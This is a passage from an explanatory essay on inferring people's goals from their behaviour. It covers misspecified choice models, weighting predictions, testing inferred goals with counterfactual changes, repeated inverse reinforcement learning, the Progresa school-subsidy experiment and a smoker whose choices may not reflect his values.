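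If the observer realises that the number of days of work needed is uncertain and lets the goal model estimate it, the record soon favours 99, and the goal model wins the comparison. Estimating only the amount of noise can make the inference worse, as it did when Alice's late paper made all her choices look random.

### When a wrong behavioural model is harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which mistakes about how people choose are harmless, for an observer who has unlimited data and finds rewards that reproduce the behaviour exactly. Under their weaker standard, a mistake is harmless if the inferred rewards always have the same best policies as the true rewards. Their stronger standard also requires both sets of rewards to rank all other policies in the same order.

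| What the observer assumes | When the best policies are still right | When the whole ranking is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Never, if the assumption is wrong | Never, even if the assumption is right |
| Softmax choice | When the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | When only β is wrong |
| Choices that maximise reward plus a bonus for variety | No simple condition | When only the size of the bonus is wrong |

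Softmax is therefore a much safer assumption than perfect optimality. Even if a person's choices look nothing like softmax, the observer will still find the best policy, provided that the person's most frequent choice in every state is the best one.

For costs-first plans, though, this guarantee covers less than it seems to. Suppose the student with three nights before her exam takes the better option with probability 0.9, however much better it is. Each night is still worth −1 to her and the exam 10. The observer assumes softmax with β = 1 and the same reward for every night, and knows that γ is 0.9 and quitting is worth 0. The observer therefore infers that studying is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than quitting every night. The only rewards that fit are 0.22 for each night and 2.2 for the exam.

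Studying every night is still the best policy under these rewards, as follows from Skalse and Abate's theorem, but the student now appears to enjoy the work. The observer would also conclude that she would rather study for one night and then quit than never start, when the reverse is true. The stronger standard excludes this error but still allows potential shaping, so it would accept a reward function in which she enjoys her evenings of study and is indifferent to the exam.

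The condition for softmax fails when people's most frequent choice is not their best, as with Alice, who relaxed on eight days out of nine. Chan and colleagues describe a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further off. An observer who assumes softmax infers that the nearby reward is not much worse than the larger one. Mistakes about which options a person had can be even more serious. In the worst case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the observer takes the person's choice for the worst one available and becomes more confident in the opposite of her true reward. The paper suggests that observers might limit the harm by deliberately erring towards milder kinds of mistake.

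Skalse and Abate also find a case where assuming the wrong discount factor does no harm. If the observer knows that only a single transition has any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. A costs-first plan falls outside this case because its costs count as negative rewards, so more than one transition has a reward.

Their conditions also don't cover the 99-day example. An observer who assumes softmax and is free to choose any rewards can fit any policy that takes every action with positive probability, but an observer comparing a few models has to accept an approximate fit. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how the error in the inferred rewards depends on the error in the behavioural model. They construct tiny biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the rewards, but also find assumptions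 under which the error in the rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Under those assumptions, improving the behavioural model lowers the maximum possible error in the rewards. An observer would have to check whether the assumptions hold for long plans.

### Weighting the predictions that matter

Steinhardt and Evans suggest a possible remedy, which is to identify the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrate on getting those right. They only sketch the idea, but it is easy to try out on their example. The observer multiplies each day's loss by a weight before adding up the total:

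w₁(−ln p₁) + w₂(−ln p₂) + … + w₁₀₀(−ln p₁₀₀)

If day 100 has a weight of 2 and every other day has a weight of 1, the enjoyment model's lowest loss is 9.82, at a daily probability of about 0.98. The goal model that predicts nine days off has a loss of 9.46, so it now scores better.

The weights are hard to justify. One obvious choice is to weight each decision by how much the person would lose by choosing differently. If the worker is working for a payoff worth 200 and her discount factor is 0.99, day 100 matters about 2.2 times as much as the average working day, which is enough to favour the goal model. But if she enjoys the work, day 100 matters no more than any other day, and equal weights favour the enjoyment model. The observer therefore can't calculate the weights without already knowing her rewards, which the weights are supposed to help find. Starting with a guess about her rewards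 and repeating the calculation doesn't solve this, because either guess would produce weights that favour it.

Some algorithms maximise a discounted sum of log-probabilities. This is also a choice of weights, and it is unhelpful because, at a discount factor of 0.99, day 100 gets only 37% of the weight of day 1.

The observer could instead give more weight to days on which the candidate models disagree. This requires a list of candidates but not the true rewards. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the disagreement between the enjoyment model and the goal model is roughly 72 times as large on day 100 as on any other day. With so much weight on one day, however, a chance event could decide the result. If the record shows only whether she worked, and she was ill on day 100, the observer would take her absence as strong evidence of a goal. The weights also would not help distinguish the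 goal model from one in which she enjoys the work but her contract ends on day 99, because both make the same prediction for day 100.

Steinhardt and Evans also mention the view that people's choices fit their values better when they spend more time on a decision, consult experts or try out the options first. The weights could also be based on this effort, which an observer can sometimes see without knowing the rewards. In the 99-day plan, most of the weight would then go on her decision to start, if she thought hard about it, and little on the routine days that followed. But people may also agonise over a choice because it is unfamiliar, and many records leave out the deliberation.

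Whichever rule the observer prefers, it is safer to fix the weights before fitting the models and then check whether other reasonable weights change the conclusion. In the example, doubling the weight of one day reverses the conclusion. An observer with no independent reason to count that day once rather than twice should treat the goal as undecided.

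## Testing the inferred goal in changed situations

Cross-validation, the usual check on a fitted model, is a weak test of a goal when the held-out choices come from the same situation. The student who cares about the exam makes every choice with the same probability as the student with the shaped rewards, who enjoys her evenings of study and is indifferent to the exam. The two explanations therefore get the same score however many nights the observer holds out.

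On a long plan, held-out choices can even favour the wrong goal. If an observer of the 99-day plan holds out 20 of the 100 days at random, there is an 80% chance that day 100 is not among them. In that case, the model that assigns the highest probability to work scores best.

Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a model attributes the 99 days to a liking for boring tasks, it will predict that the person carries on with them even when a shortcut to their real goal becomes available. Inferring the wrong goal is therefore a problem even for an observer who only wants to predict behaviour. Offering a shortcut is also a good way to test whether the inferred goal is wrong.

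### A free route to the exam

Suppose the school offers the student a free shortcut straight to the exam, available only before the first night. If the exam is worth 10 to her, the shortcut is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 4.58 for studying and 0 for quitting. With softmax choice and β = 1, she takes it with probability 0.988.

An observer who has inferred the shaped rewards (1.7, 1.85 and 1.5 for the three nights and 0 for the exam) must also choose a reward for the shortcut, which is not in the record. The simplest choice is 0, since the shortcut costs her nothing. The shortcut is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 and studying is still worth 4.58, so the observer expects her to keep studying and gives the shortcut a probability of only 0.01. If she takes it, that single choice multiplies the odds that she wants the exam by about 98, whereas ordinary nights of study could not have changed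 those odds.

The observer could instead have calculated the shortcut's reward from the potential used for the shaped rewards, which was 0 before the first night and 10 at the exam. The shortcut's reward is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the observer correctly predicts that she takes it with probability 0.988. On this reading, she enjoys an evening of study because it brings her nearer the exam, and she likes the shortcut even more because it takes her straight there.

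The prediction therefore depends on the rule for extending the rewards to new actions, and the test checks the rewards and the rule together. An observer who picks the rule after seeing her choice can explain either one, so it is safer to write the rule down beforehand.

The timing of the offer also matters. On the third night, the shortcut is still worth 9 but studying is worth 8, so a student who wants the exam takes the shortcut with probability 0.73. If the rewards are attached to the evenings instead, the probability is 0.18. Taking the shortcut that night multiplies the odds that she wants the exam by only 4, because it saves her a single evening.

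A refusal is harder to interpret. Someone who has trained for months for a marathon would turn down a lift to the finish line, even if she hated the training, because her goal includes running the distance. Similarly, the student may want to prove that she has mastered the subject, which would make an exam she reaches without studying worth less to her. If it is worth less than about 5.1, she would rather study. She may also refuse because she doubts that the offer is genuine.

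### Other changes and what they separate

The observer can make other changes too. The table compares the student who wants the exam with the one who enjoys the evenings and the one who hates quitting. For the student who hates quitting, studying and the exam are worth 0, and quitting is worth −4.58, −6.2 or −8, depending on the night. The comparison assumes that the rewards stay attached to the steps from which the observer inferred them.

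| Change before the first night | Response on the first night | Wants the exam | Enjoys the evenings | Hates quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Studies | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Free route to the exam | Takes it | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| Exam cancelled | Studies | 27% | 99% | 99% |
| Same work offered outside any course | Studies | 27% | 85% | 50% |
| Every night costs 2 more | Studies | 30% | 30% | 30% |
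| Exam one evening later | Studies | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Suppose one student stays in a course to pass the exam, another because she values the work itself, and a third because she hates dropping out. Cancelling the exam would identify the first student, but the other two would both keep working. Offering the same work outside the course would tell those two apart, because the third student would have nothing to drop out of.

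Raising the cost shows how much the exam is worth to a student who never errs, which her ordinary behaviour does not. If the observer gradually raises the cost of every night, she refuses to start once the increase passes 0.08 if the exam is worth 4 to her, or about 107 if it is worth 400. Raising the cost does not help the observer tell the three students apart, because it makes studying less attractive to all of them by the same amount.

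Moving the deadline tests how patient she is, and the effect is clearer on the third night than on the first. Suppose the observer knows that the exam is worth 10 and quitting is worth 0, and the school adds an empty evening just before the exam. With the true discount factor of 0.9, her margin for studying on the third night falls from 8 to 7.1. An observer who assumed 0.5, and so inferred a reward of 3 for that night's work, would expect a margin of 5.5. But a discount factor of 0.1 also gives 7.1, because someone that impatient gives the exam so little weight that she hardly minds waiting for it. A second empty evening separates the two, because the margin falls to 6.3 at 0.9 but stays at 7.0 at 0.1.

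### Learning from a series of tasks

Cao and colleagues showed that sufficiently different environments can reveal the rewards, up to a constant. The next questions are how many environments the observer needs and what happens if someone else chooses them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an assistant that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Her reward in each task is the sum of a known reward for the task itself, such as parking a car, and her own reward for each state, which is the same in every task. The assistant has to learn this second reward, which might include a dislike of boxing in the neighbouring cars.

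If the assistant can choose the tasks, it can learn her rewards by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Amin and colleagues use a task in which she can stay in her current state or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. If she stays, her own reward for the current state plus the task reward must be at least 0, and if she leaves, the sum must be at most 0. The assistant adjusts the task reward and tries again. It can test every state in the same task, so the number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy it needs and does not depend on the number of states.

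An observer could use the same method to measure how much the student dislikes an evening of study. Suppose the reward for an evening lies somewhere between −10 and 10. She won't study for nothing, so the reward is below 0. She accepts a payment worth 5, so the reward is above −5, and then one worth 2.5, so it is above −2.5. Seven offers are enough to estimate the reward to within 0.1.

The method works because it removes the delay between cost and reward. To learn what the exam is worth in the same way, the observer would have to give her the result immediately, with no nights of study first. The proof also assumes that she never errs. If she chooses by softmax with β = 1, she turns down about 44% of offers to pay her 1.25 for an evening that costs her 1. One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range, so the observer would need to repeat each offer many times.

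When the assistant can't choose the tasks, it proposes a course of action for each one as it comes. If the proposal falls short of the best course by more than a tolerance ε, the person counts it as a mistake and shows the assistant what she would have done. The assistant encloses all the reward functions that are still possible in an ellipsoid and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the assistant draws a smaller one around what remains. Amin and colleagues prove that

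mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

where d is the number of unknown rewards, each between −1 and 1. With four unknown rewards, as in the student's course if rewards depend only on the state, and a tolerance of 0.1, the assistant makes at most 175 mistakes. With 100 unknown rewards, the limit is about 121,000. They also prove that in the worst case every algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d.

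The assistant loses any guarantee of learning the rewards. If the student takes the same course every term, the assistant can copy her first demonstration and never make another mistake, whatever it has concluded about the exam. A wrong conclusion would show only if someone happened to offer a shortcut, and the assistant would then make a mistake on her behalf. An assistant that could no longer make a mistake in any possible task would have learned nearly the right rewards, but it can't reach that point if the tasks it meets are too similar.

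Amin and colleagues also analyse an intermediate case in which the environment is fixed but the assistant can choose the task rewards. The assistant can then learn the person's own rewards if her options lead to sufficiently varied states. If she reaches the same states whatever she does, the assistant can't learn anything about her rewards by changing the task rewards.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

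Governments sometimes change the rewards in a fixed environment on a large scale. In 1997 Mexico began Progresa, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school at least 85% of the time. To measure its effect, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments first and 186 to be controls. Schooling resembles a plan whose costs come first, because the family gives up the child's earnings now and most of the benefits come later.

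Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a model to data from the control families and from the treated families before the payments began, then used it to predict how the treated families would respond. In the model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, stays at home or, from age 12, works for pay. They value consumption and their children's schooling and time at home, with separate rewards for each child who has finished grade six or grade nine. The discount factor is fixed at 0.95 a year.

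Schools charged no fees, so Todd and Wolpin could not predict the effect of a subsidy from changes in the price of schooling. They used children's wages instead. A family that sends a child to school gives up the wage w that the child could earn. In a simplified version of their model, a subsidy of b has the same effect on the family's decision as lowering the wage to w − b. Since wages differed between families, the observer could learn how families respond to the cost of schooling before anyone received a payment.

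The table compares the predictions with what happened in 1998. The measured effect is given as a range because the groups were compared in three ways. The predicted effect was calculated by applying the subsidy to the treated families as they were in 1997.

| Children in treated villages | Actual attendance | Predicted attendance | Measured effect, in percentage points | Predicted effect, in percentage points |
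|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 7.9 to 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 3.1 to 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind in school, grade six finished | 51.5% | 58.7% | 7.1 to 21.2 | 25.9 |
| Boys aged 13–15, behind in school, grade six finished | 58.3% | 66.7% | 0.8 to 5.7 | 19.0 |

The model predicted attendance among 12- to 15-year-olds to within one percentage point, but it overestimated the subsidy's effect on boys in this age group. It also underestimated how many of them would attend without the subsidy, predicting that 68.8% would attend in the control villages in 1998, when 72.5% did. These errors partly cancelled, so an observer who checked only the attendance rates would have missed both.

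The predictions were worst for children who had finished primary school but fallen behind, many of whom were deciding whether to continue. These groups contained only 66 girls and 96 boys, so the experiment did not measure the effects precisely. The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), concludes that the predicted effects track the experimental ones. That is fair for girls, but it overstates the match for boys if the working paper's figures are a guide.

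This is a much harder test than predicting more choices by the same families without a subsidy, but it reveals little about long-term goals because families received the money during the school year. Even parents who ignored the future would have had a reason to respond. A better test would be a bonus that families receive only when a child finishes grade nine. The experiment did not include one, but Todd and Wolpin simulated a bonus of 30,000 pesos and predicted that the share of children finishing would rise by about 10 percentage points. A bonus three years away keeps 86% of its value at a discount factor of 0.95 but only 12.5% at 0.5. The response to a real bonus would therefore show whether parents look ahead, which Todd and Wolpin assumed in their model.

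The response to the subsidy also does not show why parents value schooling. *Education Choices in Mexico* (Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, 2010) also reproduces the programme's effect, using a model in which families weigh the costs of schooling against its benefits for the child. Todd and Wolpin describe an early version of that model as one in which families maximise each child's lifetime income, whereas parents in Todd and Wolpin's own model value schooling itself. The comparison is uneven because Attanasio and colleagues fitted their model partly to families already receiving payments. Still, if both goals can explain the response, the observer needs another change, such as a rise in the wages of educated workers, to tell them apart.

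A payment can also change more than the price of schooling. Attanasio and colleagues doubt that families treat a grant like a wage, since money may be worth more or less to them when a child is at school. They also find that children's wages rose in the treated villages because fewer children were looking for work. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) adjusts predictions for a possible stigma from the programme, which would change parents' preferences.

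A forecast can succeed even in a changed situation without a model of what people want. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (2018) compared Todd and Wolpin's kind of economic model with standard prediction methods, such as random forests, on the Progresa data. The prediction methods forecast attendance more accurately out of sample, while the economic model did better in long-term simulations.

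Economists disagree about whether to hold back experimental data when fitting a model. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* argues that the practice is appealing but not well grounded. Galiani and Pantano recommend using some of the experimental variation to fit the model and saving some to test it. An observer who fits the model to all the data can still use the changed situation to choose between goals, but has no data left to check whether they kept adjusting the model until it matched.

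The model can also help choose the next test. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) uses a model of school choice to design a second Progresa experiment, aimed at finding the payments that most increase secondary school completion. The experiment shows only current enrolment, so the model has to connect this to completion years later. The new design reduces the expected loss from choosing the wrong policy by up to 70% compared with repeating the original design.

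### A smoker who doesn't value smoking

All these tests depend on finding a situation in which two explanations predict different behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which this may not be enough. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment were available. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think he would start again whatever happened. The theory that he values smoking would predict his behaviour accurately in a wide range of situations, but they don't think this shows that he does. They would expect an AI assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

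Suppose one theory gives Bob a reward of 5 for each cigarette and another gives him −5 for going without. Both predict the same choice whenever he can smoke or abstain. A treatment that removes the craving should separate the theories, because someone who smokes only to relieve a craving should want it. But suppose Bob refuses the treatment because of what he believes about his health or his chances of relapse. An observer who assumes those beliefs are accurate will treat his refusal as evidence that he enjoys smoking.

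An observer who allowed for false beliefs might do better. If Bob is in denial, he could change his mind after seeing a scan of his lungs. Steinhardt and Evans claim only that standard IRL algorithms would not find a person's true values, even with data from an infinite series of random counterfactual situations. They think people recognise addiction from experience and insight into what others value, which is hard to turn into formal assumptions. If some change would make Bob stop, a better model might find it. If nothing would, behaviour alone can't settle the disagreement, because it is no longer about what he will do.

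The same difficulty can arise with a long plan. Someone may pursue a career that her parents chose, turn down every chance to leave, and still not value the career.

### Choices people make after reflection

One response is to rely only on the choices people make after careful thought, expert advice or a trial period, instead of just giving those choices extra weight. The observer then only needs to predict what a person would choose on reflection, not explain everything she does.

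Giving more weight to reflective choices could make sense of Bob's behaviour. If he smokes 20 cigarettes a day, he chooses to smoke 7,300 times a year, but he might also spend one afternoon with a doctor and decide to stop. An algorithm that counted all these choices equally would give his decision to stop almost no weight, whereas an observer who trusted reflective choices would treat it as the best evidence of what he wants. The approach also suits plans whose costs come first, because people deciding whether to start one have to weigh the costs against the payoff, which they may not do on an ordinary evening of work.

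Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that turning this idea into tractable algorithms that learn safely "remains a challenging problem". One obstacle is that people seldom reflect at length, so the observer usually has to predict what they would choose if they did. That prediction requires extending the model to situations outside the record, as with the student's shortcut.

Reflection can also go wrong. If Bob is in denial, he may spend the afternoon finding reasons to carry on smoking. A doctor could correct him, but then his choice depends on whom he consults, and somebody has to decide which experts count. If he resolves to stop but lights a cigarette that evening, the observer needs a reason beyond his behaviour for treating the resolution as his real preference.

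Trial periods are especially misleading for plans whose costs come first, because people experience the costs without the payoff. A student who tries the course for one night gets a reward of −1 and doesn't reach the exam. If she judges the course by that night, she will give up a plan that was worth 4.58 to her. She could learn more from students who have already taken the exam, although those who got that far probably wanted it most.
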